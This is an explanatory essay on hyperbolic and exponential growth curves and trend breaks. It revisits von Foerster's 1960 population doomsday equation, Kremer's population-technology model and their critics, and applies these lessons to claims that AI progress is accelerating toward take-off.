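# Hyperbolic growth curves, trend breaks and claims that AI progress is accelerating

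## Exponential curves, hyperbolas and trend breaks

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time is also constant and the quantity is finite at every date.

World population is the classic case of faster-than-exponential growth. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, points out that it took 121 years to grow from one billion to two, but only 48 to grow from two billion to four. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbola to population figures and found that the curve became infinite on 13 November 2026.

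Forecasters now fit similar curves to measures of AI progress. A simpler alternative is a steady trend that changed pace once, at a date called a breakpoint. The two can look almost the same in the data collected so far but imply very different futures. The choice between them therefore matters a lot for forecasts of take-off, a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI contributes to its own improvement.

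### The two equations

Let N be the size of something, such as a population, and let dN/dt be the speed at which it grows. Exponential growth follows from one assumption, that the speed is proportional to the size:

dN/dt = aN

In exponential growth, dN/dt = aN, so the proportional growth rate, (dN/dt)/N, is a constant, a. This rate is also the rate of change of ln N, so ln N rises in a straight line and N = N₀e^(at), where N₀ is the starting size. The doubling time is ln 2 / a, or about 0.69/a, whatever the size of N. At 7% a year, it is about ten years.

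Hyperbolic growth needs one change, a square:

dN/dt = aN²

The percentage rate is now aN, which rises as N rises. In a population, this means that each extra person has children and also raises everyone else's rate of increase, perhaps by inventing a better plough. To solve the equation, divide by N². The result is that 1/N falls by the same amount, a, every year. A quantity that falls in a straight line from a positive value must hit zero, and when 1/N hits zero N is infinite. Writing T for that date and C for 1/a gives

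N = C/(T − t)

The singularity date T, counted from the start, is 1/(aN₀), so it depends only on a and the starting size N₀. The percentage growth rate at time t is 1/(T − t), the reciprocal of the time left. N doubles whenever the time left halves, so each doubling takes half the time remaining. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (Nielsen, 2017) gives a curve with a singularity around 2078. On that curve, a doubling that starts in the year 1000 takes 540 years, and one that starts in 2000 takes 40.

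The square is one case of the general form dN/dt = aN^(1+δ), which has the solution N = C/(T − t)^(1/δ) when δ is above zero. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, stress that any positive δ, however small, produces a singularity. A larger δ makes doubling times shrink faster. Each doubling takes 2^(−δ) times as long as the last, or half as long when δ = 1. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use δ = 0.39, a value from an earlier model of AI systems doing AI research, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Starting from a growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, their smooth equation reaches its singularity in less than 17 months. They offer the number as an illustration, not a forecast.

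Growth can be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of a quantity that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the quantity follows e^(0.05t²), which eventually exceeds every exponential but is finite on every date. Ord's general test is to add up the time needed for each successive small gain as the quantity grows without limit. If the total is finite, there is a singularity. The total is finite for dN/dt = N² but infinite for dN/dt = N log N, even though the percentage growth rate keeps rising in that case too. Hyperbolic growth would produce shrinking doubling times, but so would these other kinds of growth, so shrinking doubling times don't prove that a curve is hyperbolic.

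### A ten-year example

If T = 10 years and C = 10, then N = 10/(10 − t), which starts at 1. N doubles each time the time left before T halves, so it reaches 2 with five years left and 4 with two and a half years left.

| Year | N | Length of the doubling just finished | Average slope on a logarithmic scale | 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 years | 0.2 doublings a year | 0.5 |
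| 7.5 | 4 | 2.5 years | 0.4 doublings a year | 0.25 |
| 8.75 | 8 | 1.25 years | 0.8 doublings a year | 0.125 |

This curve bends upward throughout on a logarithmic scale, where an exponential is a straight line. The fourth doubling ends in year 9.375, the fifth ends about four months later, and infinitely many happen before year 10. Ord describes a version by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AIs doing the research that keeps chips improving. Each doubling of computing speed makes these AI researchers twice as fast, so the doublings take two years, then one, then half a year, and infinitely many happen within four years.

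A singularity date such as year 10 is a property of the formula, which must fail before that date. Hardly anyone reads it as a prediction. Johansen and Sornette treat singularities as idealisations that foreshadow a change of regime. That is a reasonable reading, but it means the fitted curve can't show what the new regime will be.

### How each shape passes for the other

An analyst who has data from this curve up to year 8.75 but doesn't know the formula might describe it with two straight lines on the logarithmic scale. The lines would show a large break wherever the analyst put the breakpoint, although the curve has none. With the breakpoint at year 5, the first line rises 0.2 doublings a year and the second 0.53, so the slope ratio (the slope after the break divided by the slope before) is 2.7. At year 7.5, the slopes are 0.27 and 0.8, a ratio of 3. Even at year 1, where no break is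 visible on a chart, the ratio is 2.4.

These lines join points on the curve, but lines fitted separately by least squares also get steeper from one stretch to the next. The slope of each fitted line is a weighted average of the curve's slope over that stretch, and this curve is steeper in every later stretch. A computer search for the best breakpoint will find one. Its position depends a good deal on where the data end, and it tends to move later as new data come in.

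Nielsen makes this point by plotting 1/N, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line going down (the last column of the table falls by 0.1 every year). No point on a straight line stands out as the start of an explosion. This is mathematically correct. Nielsen also concludes that one mechanism must have driven human population and economic growth throughout history, and disagrees with economists who divide it into regimes. A straight-looking chart of reciprocals is weak support for that historical claim, because it squeezes the largest and most recent values into a narrow band near zero. If N in year 8.75 were 12 instead of 8, the reciprocal would fall only from 0.125 to 0.083.

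A broken trend can also be mistaken for a hyperbola. Suppose a quantity grows exponentially at 0.2 doublings a year until year 5 and at 0.53 after that. Its values at years 0, 5 and 8.75 are 1, 2 and 8, the same as the hyperbola's. A fourth observation at year 7.5 would help, because the broken trend gives 5 and the hyperbola 4, but many capability measures are too rough to distinguish those values from one reading. After year 8.75 the curves diverge quickly, and by year 9.9 the hyperbola is at 100 and the broken trend at about 12.

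More flexible formulas make the problem worse because they fit small datasets more easily. The general power form has three adjustable constants and can pass through any three points that show acceleration. A broken line has four constants, namely a starting level, two slopes and a date. Scores such as AIC and BIC penalize a model for extra constants, but they cannot make up for missing data.

### Three claims about acceleration

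The claim that AI is accelerating may mean only that progress is faster than it used to be, or that the speed-up is continuous and feeds on itself, or that the fitted curve will hold beyond the last data point. Writers often move from one claim to the next, but the evidence for each is different.

Showing that progress has sped up requires a consistent measure with enough data before and after the supposed change. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, provides close to the best evidence available. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four capability measures, including a straight line, a broken line and a hyperbola, and scored each curve on how well it predicted later data left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up. The fourth, based on a coding test that allows few attempts and no outside tools,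 showed none, though it had only about a year of early data.

Across the three measures on which progress sped up, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. On any single measure, several upward-bending curves fit about as well. The speed-up therefore looks real, at least in programming and mathematics, where most of the evidence lies, but its shape is still uncertain.

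Whether progress appears to be accelerating also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord notes that chess programs have improved in a roughly straight line on the Elo rating scale, but Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord shows that a singularity would still appear on a logarithmic scale, because if a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, so does its logarithm.

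Feedback is harder to establish, because the cause of a curve can't be inferred from its shape alone. A capability curve could bend upward simply because companies were buying computing power at an increasing rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines "self-sustaining acceleration" with outside inputs held fixed, so that technology must grow at a higher percentage rate when its level is higher, given the same human researchers and the same computing power. In the notation above, this means that δ is greater than zero after removing the effect of rising inputs.

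They estimate it roughly using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale of model ability based on many benchmarks. They calculate that each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is about 9%, and rising. They stress that this rough figure is uncertain, but it does estimate the right quantity. To improve it, they want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is more pessimistic, finding no agreed measure of the automation of AI research and no clear understanding of what data would measure the loop.

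Epoch AI acknowledges in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that its method there looks for a single breakpoint, while real accelerations might be more gradual. Li and colleagues calculate how much data an ideal observer would need to detect a gradual acceleration. This observer sees every improvement arrive and must decide whether improvements are coming at a constant or a rising rate. The observer would need about 29 improvements if each adds 10% to capability, and about 130 if each adds 1%, according to their approximate formula with δ = 0.39 and a 5% error level. The observer also knows the starting rate and the exact size of the acceleration to look for. Real analysts know neither, and they see model releases rather than individual improvements.

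Extending a curve requires a record of successful forecasts and some reason to think that growth will not hit a limit first. A close fit is a poor substitute, because curves with different predictions can fit the same data. Johansen and Sornette fixed the singularity date for world population at 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn, and all three curves captured the acceleration. The same problem arises with AI data. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete, and reported exponential growth since 2019. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a 2026 conference paper, instead fits an S-curve to METR's data and puts the point of fastest growth in the past. The ECI does not support that reading, since Epoch AI finds that the best scores on it have risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

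Frictions usually slow hyperbolic growth long before the singularity, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), and nobody knows when they would set in for automated AI research. One likely friction is that each step takes some minimum time. Suppose that in the ten-year example each doubling requires one round of designing and training a new system, and that no round can take less than a month. On the hyperbola, N reaches 60 when two months remain, and the next doubling takes one month. From then on N can at best double monthly, which is exponential growth of 4,096-fold a year, so N is still finite at year 10. Ord proves more generally that if the time for each round has a fixed minimum, there is no singularity, however much each round achieves. Ord also shows that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out a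 singularity.

A take-off forecast needs both feedback and an argument that the feedback will last. Without feedback, the speed-up may be the one-time effect of a new technique, and the natural forecast is the new, steeper straight line. In the example, that line gives nine doublings by year 20, a 512-fold rise. Feedback that operates today could still run into a shortage of chips, data or research time next year. A speed-up without feedback can still matter a great deal. Ord observes that if AI made research ten times faster and the curve otherwise kept its old shape, each year would bring as much progress as a decade of human-only research, along with many of the dangers people associate with an explosion.

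## The 1960 equation that put infinite population in November 2026

The population hyperbola with a singularity in November 2026 comes from a five-page article in *Science*, dated 4 November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian American physicist at the University of Illinois, wrote it with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, a historian's account of the episode (MacEachern, 2026), identifies Mora and Amiot as his students. Newspapers and magazines around the world covered the article, partly because its title named the day and it warned that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death". The article was partly a joke, but it also contained a hypothesis about why population growth speeds up and a formula precise enough for later data to contradict.

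### Why more people might mean faster growth

Von Foerster and colleagues start with a population in paradise, with unlimited food and no hazards. Its birth and death rates are constant, so it grows exponentially. Biologists usually adjust this model by letting the growth rate fall as the population grows, because crowded animals compete for food and attract predators. The result is the logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off at a ceiling. It describes fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

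Raymond Pearl and others predicted one ceiling after another for world population, which passed each of them, as *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* (2021) recounts.

Von Foerster and colleagues thought that communication made the difference. Creatures that barely communicate have to compete with one another. People can form coalitions, and in the extreme case a whole population acts like one player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition might cope better with hazards and even improve living conditions, so the authors let the growth rate rise with population:

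growth rate = a₀N^(1/k)

This is the general power form from the previous section, with δ = 1/k. If τ is the number of years left before the singularity date, the solution is N = K/τ^k and the growth rate is k/τ. Economists later derived a similar equation from technological change, in Kremer's model.

The authors expected population to have only a weak effect on growth, and so a small value of 1/k. Smith and Moore, in teaching material for the Mathematical Association of America, ask students to check whether 1/k really was small. The fitted value was actually about 1.01, so a population twice as large grew at about twice the percentage rate. This is strong feedback, but the fit can't show that coalitions caused it, and the article contains no separate measure of communication.

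### Twenty-four estimates and three constants

The authors searched reference works and found 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to the 1950s. Their sources included encyclopaedias, almanacs and yearbooks from the League of Nations. They dropped figures that looked like copies of one another, since a repeated guess would otherwise count twice. A least-squares fit then gave

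N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with these stated errors:

| Constant | Value | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity date | 2026.87 | ± 5.50 years |
| K | 1.79 × 10¹¹ | ± 0.14 × 10¹¹ |
| k | 0.990 | ± 0.009 |

The curve typically differed from the population estimates by about 7%. The predicted date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the exact day was a joke. The stated error alone gives a range of May 2021 to May 2032.

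Under this formula, the population doubles in about half the time left until November 2026, so the doubling that starts in 1960 takes 34 years. (The article prints the fraction as 0.445, which would make it 30 years, but its equation gives 0.503.) Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, extends the sequence and finds that the doubling time would be about five years in 2016 and six months at the end of 2025.

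One of von Foerster and colleagues' two arguments for trusting the date was that earlier rulers could have used the formula too. With the evidence of their own day, Charlemagne would have found the singularity to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The errors shrink, but so does the time left until the singularity. As a share of that time, they are roughly 25% for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and 14% for Napoleon. These are also not real forecasts, because von Foerster and colleagues chose the formula after seeing all the data.

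They also argued that they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond their last observation, which is true in calendar time. But under their formula, population doubles fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, from about 95 million to 2.7 billion, and then infinitely many times in the extrapolated 4%.

Run backwards, the formula puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, far longer than any estimate of the age of the universe. The paper treats this as a bit of fun and notes that its assumption about communication loses its meaning in the remote past. But the result should also have caused some worry, because it is a sign that the equation goes wrong for small populations.

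### The formula against later population

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, rounded. The formula's values are for the start of each year and the UN's are for the middle, but the six-month difference matters only in the last row.

| Year | Formula, billions | UN estimate, billions | Formula growth, % a year | Actual growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
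| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14 | 0.9 |

The formula underestimated world population for more than thirty years. In 1960 it gave 2.8 billion people, when there were already about 3 billion, and by 1975 it was about 12% too low. The gap then closed, and after around the start of 1994 the formula's figure rose quickly above the real one. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993, halfway to the predicted doomsday.

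World population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year and has mostly fallen since, while the formula requires it to rise every year. The formula's growth rate passed the real one in the mid-1970s, but its population figure was then 12% below the real population and took nearly twenty years to catch up.

The formula matched the size of the population most closely when its growth rate was badly wrong. It gives 5.6 billion for the start of 1994, and *Population Question Revisited* (Moffett, 1994) gave the same figure for that year. Moffett calculated that at the current growth rate population would double by 2035, or in about 41 years, while under the formula it would have doubled in 17.

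Fitting a curve to population levels hides a slowdown in growth because the population in any year reflects all the growth before it. If growth runs half a percentage point a year below the curve's rate, the population takes about 14 years to fall 7% below the curve, a gap equal to the ordinary scatter in the historical estimates. Moffett notes that the population kept climbing after the growth rate fell from its record high because poorer countries had so many young people. The number of people added each year did not peak until about 1990.

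Growth rates require much better data than population totals do. A 1% error in one year's population hardly matters for the total, but it can shift that year's growth rate by a percentage point, about half the peak value. For most of the two millennia in the 1960 fit, nobody could have calculated a useful annual rate. By the 1970s demographers could, and the downturn in growth rates was visible in the data.

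### Projections, forecasts and two progress checks

In March 1961, *Science* printed letters from six critics of the article, with a reply from von Foerster and colleagues. A second exchange, with the demographer Ansley Coale, followed in June. The two sides disagreed about method as much as about the date. Demographers worked from fertility and mortality, and expected growth to settle down. Von Foerster's side treated humanity as a single communicating system that could enlarge its own resources, and saw no stability in the record. They also disagreed about how to handle the data.

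The three authors published a reply in April 1962, which Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*, a bibliography of the debate, lists as *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, whereas a projection works out what would follow from stated assumptions, so a wrong result may discredit only those assumptions.

The 1960 article contains both a projection and a forecast. Its subtitle is a projection, since population approaches infinity only "if it grows as it has grown" over the last two millennia. But the article also makes a forecast when it states that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years". The distinction is fair, but it can't be used to defend a formula once someone has used that formula to predict a date.

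For a while the forecast seemed to be doing well. The mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science* in 1975 whether doomsday was on target, and Umpleby published a follow-up there in 1987 titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Both found population on or ahead of the curve, and the table confirms this. In 1987, however, population was growing by 1.8% a year, while the formula required 2.5%. Umpleby was right about the level, but comparing growth rates would have shown that population was losing its lead over the curve.

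By 2010 population levels had also departed from the 1960 equation. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms added the data since 1960, found that they no longer supported the model, and proposed S-shaped curves with a ceiling and five adjustable constants. The extra constants let the curves bend where the data do, but a ceiling estimated this way needs some caution, since population outgrew the one Pearl estimated.

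Cohen says the formula failed because von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the formula but a little unfair to the article, which ends by discussing how to bring the average family down to just above two children. Von Foerster and his coauthors wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady, though they thought this would be extraordinarily difficult. They mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on larger families as suggestions already in circulation. They did not foresee that birth rates would fall so widely because of decisions within families.

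According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and used the equation to get attention for birth control. Rocha, who discussed the article with von Foerster, argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the larger point was that extrapolation fails in systems that regulate themselves. The passage on the peoplo-stat gives this reading some support, but the rulers' forecasts and the 4% argument are harder to reconcile with it, because they make sense only as reasons to trust the extrapolation.

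### Yakovenko's reanalysis: a slow start and a break near 1700

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) revisited the question with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found four stages, where the 1960 article had one.

From 10,000 to about 3000 BCE, population grew roughly exponentially, taking about 2,800 years to multiply by 2.7. (The abstract gives 2,080 years, but 2,800 agrees with the paper's other constants.) Had that pace continued, there would be only about 0.2 billion people today.

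After 3000 BCE, growth became faster than exponential. Yakovenko describes it with an equation that adds the two kinds of growth together:

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

Growth is nearly exponential while N is small and the first term dominates, but the curve becomes a hyperbola as N grows and the squared term dominates. With Yakovenko's constants, the squared term overtook the first in 1191, at a population of 0.39 billion. This curve has its singularity in the year 3130 and would put the present population at about 0.8 billion, a tenth of the real number.

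Around 1700 the data turn sharply upward. Yakovenko fits the same equation with new constants, under which a population of a given size adds roughly four times as many people per year as before. The new curve soon becomes almost a pure hyperbola, with an extrapolated singularity in 2030. The two fitted curves cross in 1693, which is only an approximate date for the change.

Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, citing a nearly linear relation between population and atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1700 to 2000. The explanation is plausible, but the relation is only modest evidence for it, because a larger population would burn more fuel whatever caused it to grow.

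Population fell below the hyperbola before 2000, although Yakovenko's plot of 1/N visibly bends away from its straight line only after that year. With the paper's own constants, the hyperbola gives about 8.5 billion people for 2000, but the actual population was 6.1 billion. With N in billions, the reciprocals are 0.12 and 0.16, and the plot starts near 1.7 in 1700, so the gap is easy to miss.

To describe the bend, Yakovenko borrows a formula from quantum physics that rounds off the singularity:

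N = C/√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Far from 2030, this formula closely matches the old hyperbola. Near 2030, the 32-year term under the square root keeps N finite, and population peaks at 8.23 billion before falling to 5.8 billion in 2062. The UN's 2024 report puts the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko allows that the peak might come a decade or two late, but the formula already seems to be wrong. Like an earlier curve, it follows population levels closely but has the wrong slope at the end. It implies growth of about 0.65% in 2023, when the real rate was about 0.9%. World Bank data, which Yakovenko used, give a population of 8.062 billion for 2023. At roughly 70 million more people each year, the total would have passed the predicted peak of 8.23 billion around the end of 2025.

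A failed forecast would not disprove the historical finding, but Yakovenko's population figures weaken the idea that one law held for two millennia. For the time of Christ, the 1960 formula gives about 95 million people and Yakovenko's early curve gives about 190 million. The 1960 fit had an average error of 7% across 24 estimates, which leaves no room for one that is off by a factor of two, so its early estimates must have been well below Yakovenko's. The long straight line therefore depended partly on the figures in the reference books of the time. For 10,000 BCE, the formula gives about 16 million people, against 4.5 million in Yakovenko's data.

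Yakovenko's version also has weaknesses. Yakovenko judges the curves mainly by how they look against the data, without a score such as AIC, and the early population figures are still reconstructions. The number of stages is open to argument too, because *Global population* (2024), a separate reanalysis of data since the start of the Holocene, finds several changes of pace, including one around the fall of the Roman Empire.

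 What survives is a hyperbolic stretch that began around 1700 and covers little more than three doublings.

### The day itself

13 November 2026 has now passed, and the size of the world's population refutes the formula. The date passing isn't enough to refute it, because the formula's stated error allows a singularity as late as May 2032. But even if the singularity moved to that late date and the other constants stayed the same, the formula would give a population of about 33 billion today. UN projections put the number on 13 November at about 8.3 billion, growing by less than 1% a year.

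## Kremer's model of population and technology

Economists attribute the faster growth of larger populations to invention, whereas von Foerster and colleagues attributed it to coalitions. More people produce more inventions, and better technology lets the land support more people. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this idea into a model and tested it in two ways. One test used estimates of world population going back a million years. The other compared parts of the world that had no contact with each other for thousands of years, so it doesn't depend on the shape of the world population curve.

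### From more people to faster growth

The model starts from an unusual property of ideas. Only one person can eat a loaf of bread, but any number of farmers can use the same design for a plough, and the design costs no more to invent if a million of them use it. Economists call this property nonrivalry. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a world with twice as many people gets twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Let A be the level of technology, N the population and g the research productivity of one person. Then

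(dA/dt)/A = gN

The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. Output is AN^α, where α is less than one because the amount of land is fixed and each extra worker adds less than the last. Income per person is therefore AN^(α−1), which falls as population rises. Above some income level ȳ population grows, and below it population shrinks, so income keeps returning to ȳ. The population that technology can support is

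N = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

It follows that the percentage growth rate of population is 1/(1−α) times that of technology. Putting in the first equation gives

(dN/dt)/N = gN/(1−α)

This is the hyperbolic equation dN/dt = aN², with a = g/(1−α). Kremer generously estimates that land's share of output, 1−α, is about one third. With that value, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

The exact square depends on the assumption in the equation above that each invention raises technology by a fixed percentage. Kremer also considers a more general version, dA/dt = gN^ψA^φ, which makes the population growth rate proportional to N raised to the power ψ − (1−α)(1−φ). If each invention instead adds a fixed amount (ψ = 1, φ = 0), the power is 2/3 rather than 1, and growth is still hyperbolic.

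The model describes the whole world or any isolated region, so it doesn't imply that populous countries grow faster than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich because it can use technology from everywhere, not because it invented much of it.

### Why population does not become infinite

The simple equation has a singularity, but Kremer's fuller model avoids it. The simple version assumes that population adjusts immediately to new technology. In the fuller model, population adjusts gradually, at a speed that depends on income. At low incomes, population growth rises with income because fewer people die. It peaks at some income y* and then falls. Kremer cites several reasons for the fall, including that people with higher wages give up more income when they spend time raising children.

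As population rises, technology improves faster. Income per person would stay constant only if population growth sped up to match, but in a poor world population grows faster only when income is higher, so income rises slowly. Eventually technology improves so quickly that population can't keep up even at its maximum growth rate. Income then rises past y*, and population growth slows.

The slowdown since the 1960s therefore fits the fuller model. This is weak evidence for the model, however, because Kremer was writing after population growth had peaked and took its rise and fall from existing research on income and fertility. Kremer also left quantifying this transition to later work, so the model gives no date for it. In one version, where each invention still raises technology by a fixed percentage and population growth never falls to zero, both population and the growth rate of income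 increase without limit.

### A regression over a million years

For the first test, Kremer divided the time from one million BC to 1990 into 37 periods and compared the growth rate in each period with the population at the start of that period. His population figures came from the ecologist Edward Deevey for dates before 10,000 BC, from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* for 10,000 BC to 1900, and mostly from the United Nations for later dates.

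Each extra billion people was associated with population growth 0.524 percentage points a year faster (standard error 0.026). The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires, and explained 92% of the variation in growth rates. When Kremer estimated the power of N from the data, he got values from about 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the weights and on whether he included the last two periods. If population had followed the fitted line from its 1990 level, it would have become infinite in about 2026, the same year as in the 1960 fit.

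But most of this fit comes from the twentieth century. The seven periods that start in 1920 or later contain 74% of the variation in population size. Running the same regression on Kremer's table with the later periods left out gives much smaller coefficients:

| Periods included | Number of periods | Extra growth per billion people, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ending by 1500 | 21 | 0.12 |
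| Ending by 1700 | 24 | 0.18 |
| Ending by 1800 | 26 | 0.36 |
| All, to 1990 | 37 | 0.52 |

The first coefficient has a standard error of 0.11, and its regression explains only 6% of the variation. The data up to 1500 are therefore compatible with no relationship, but they don't refute the model either. Kremer points out that random errors in population figures hide a real relationship, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast.

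Kremer anticipated the objection that the pattern holds only after the Industrial Revolution. Kremer's main answer was to give longer periods more weight, since wars and plagues average out over them. With these weights, population has a statistically significant effect on population growth in every sample that ends after 4000 BC. Kremer also compared average population growth of 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 with 0.073% a year from then to 1600.

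In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) disputes this evidence. A regression over the whole period mainly detects that growth is faster now than before. Garfinkel notes that a world with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards would also produce a positive relationship, although its growth rate changed only once. An analyst has to examine the data from before the break to distinguish a long acceleration from a single break.

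Garfinkel fitted the power of N to data starting in 10,000 BC, adding one observation at a time. The power was not significantly above zero, the value for exponential growth, until the data extended to about 1750. For data up to 1700, the range was roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes Kremer's value of 1. Giving long periods more weight produced a power above zero for most of history, but this was largely due to one observation, the period from 10,000 to 5000 BC. Without that observation, the power was again not significantly above zero until around the Industrial Revolution.

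*Population and Technology*, an early draft by Birchenall (2007), tested the hyperbolic curve as a forecast. A hyperbola fitted to the estimates up to 200 BC reached the modern population by about the year 1000. A second fit, using data up to 1500, showed no hyperbolic growth and put the population in 2000 below one billion, when it was about six billion.

### Where the early figures come from

The early population estimates differ enough to change the result. For around the year 1, the four datasets in Kremer's paper give 133, 170, 256 and 300 million people. For 4000 BC, McEvedy and Jones estimate 7 million and Deevey estimates 86.5 million, over twelve times as many.

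The acceleration in Kremer's comparison of long averages depends on using McEvedy and Jones's estimate of 170 million people for the year 1. With the highest estimate, 300 million from the demographer John Durand, growth slows slightly, from 0.043% a year before the year 1 to 0.037% a year from then to 1600.

McEvedy and Jones chose their low figure for the year 1 partly for the shape of the curve. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, quotes their explanation that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone agreed on. Kremer had argued that if they filled gaps with exponential curves, his model would be harder to confirm. That's true of smoothing between two known dates. But a low figure for the year 1 reduces estimated growth before that date and increases it afterwards, which is the pattern Kremer was looking for.

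Many of the figures for individual countries look equally artificial. Guinnane finds that McEvedy and Jones gave 35% of countries the same percentage growth between the years 1 and 1000. In their figures, Austria gains exactly 250,000 people every fifty years from 1650 to 1800. Their figures for Burma go back to 400 BC, but the only evidence they cite is a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses that began in 1871. For dates before 1500, they often estimated a place's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. This is a particular problem for Kremer because half of his model is the claim that technology determines population, and estimates made this way already rest on an assumption close to that.

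Deevey's figures have a similar flaw. According to Birchenall, Deevey assumed that humans steadily occupied more land and lived more densely on it, and together these assumptions make growth accelerate. Birchenall adds that a different constant growth rate for each of three eras fits Deevey's numbers remarkably well. Kremer used Deevey's figures only for dates before 10,000 BC, but Garfinkel traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

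Kremer reran the regression on Durand's, Deevey's and the economist Colin Clark's figures and got coefficients between 0.50 and 0.82. These results add only limited support, because every dataset includes the same modern surge in population.

In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, but thought that discarding them hardly changed how the two theories compared. He argued that a continuous acceleration needs fewer adjustable constants than a series of separate eras, and that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel replied that both theories are meant to explain the later acceleration, so it can't decide between them. That seems right for the question of what happened before 1500.

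David Roodman, who has built a related model of economic output, pointed out that rejecting a power of 1 does not rule out a singularity. Garfinkel accepted this, and the range of −0.2 to 0.5 does include slower hyperbolas as well as exponential growth. Roodman also defended Kremer for checking whether the regression's errors were independent, which most writers on the subject never do. The check suggested that they were not, since the main regression had a Durbin–Watson statistic of 1.10 and independent errors give a value near 2. Kremer suggested that a break around 200 BC might explain the low value.

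Better data may come from archaeology. Garfinkel looked at studies that estimate regional populations by counting radiocarbon-dated remains. Most showed short bursts of growth, often followed by stagnation or decline. Christiano doubted that such counts can track population while people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that these counts are useless for this question. *A note on historical economic growth*, a response to Garfinkel's post, still calls the historical record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

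### Regions separated by rising seas

Kremer's second test avoids most of these problems. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, the sea flooded land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If the regions began with similar technology and similar numbers of people per square kilometre, the larger ones started with more people and therefore more inventors. By 1500, just after Columbus's voyage, the larger regions should have had better technology and denser populations than the smaller ones.

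| Region | Land area, million km² | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Kremer ranks the regions' technology in the same order as their land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked some mainland tools, including boomerangs and spear-throwers, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to population, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, or one time in 120 with Flinders Island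 included.

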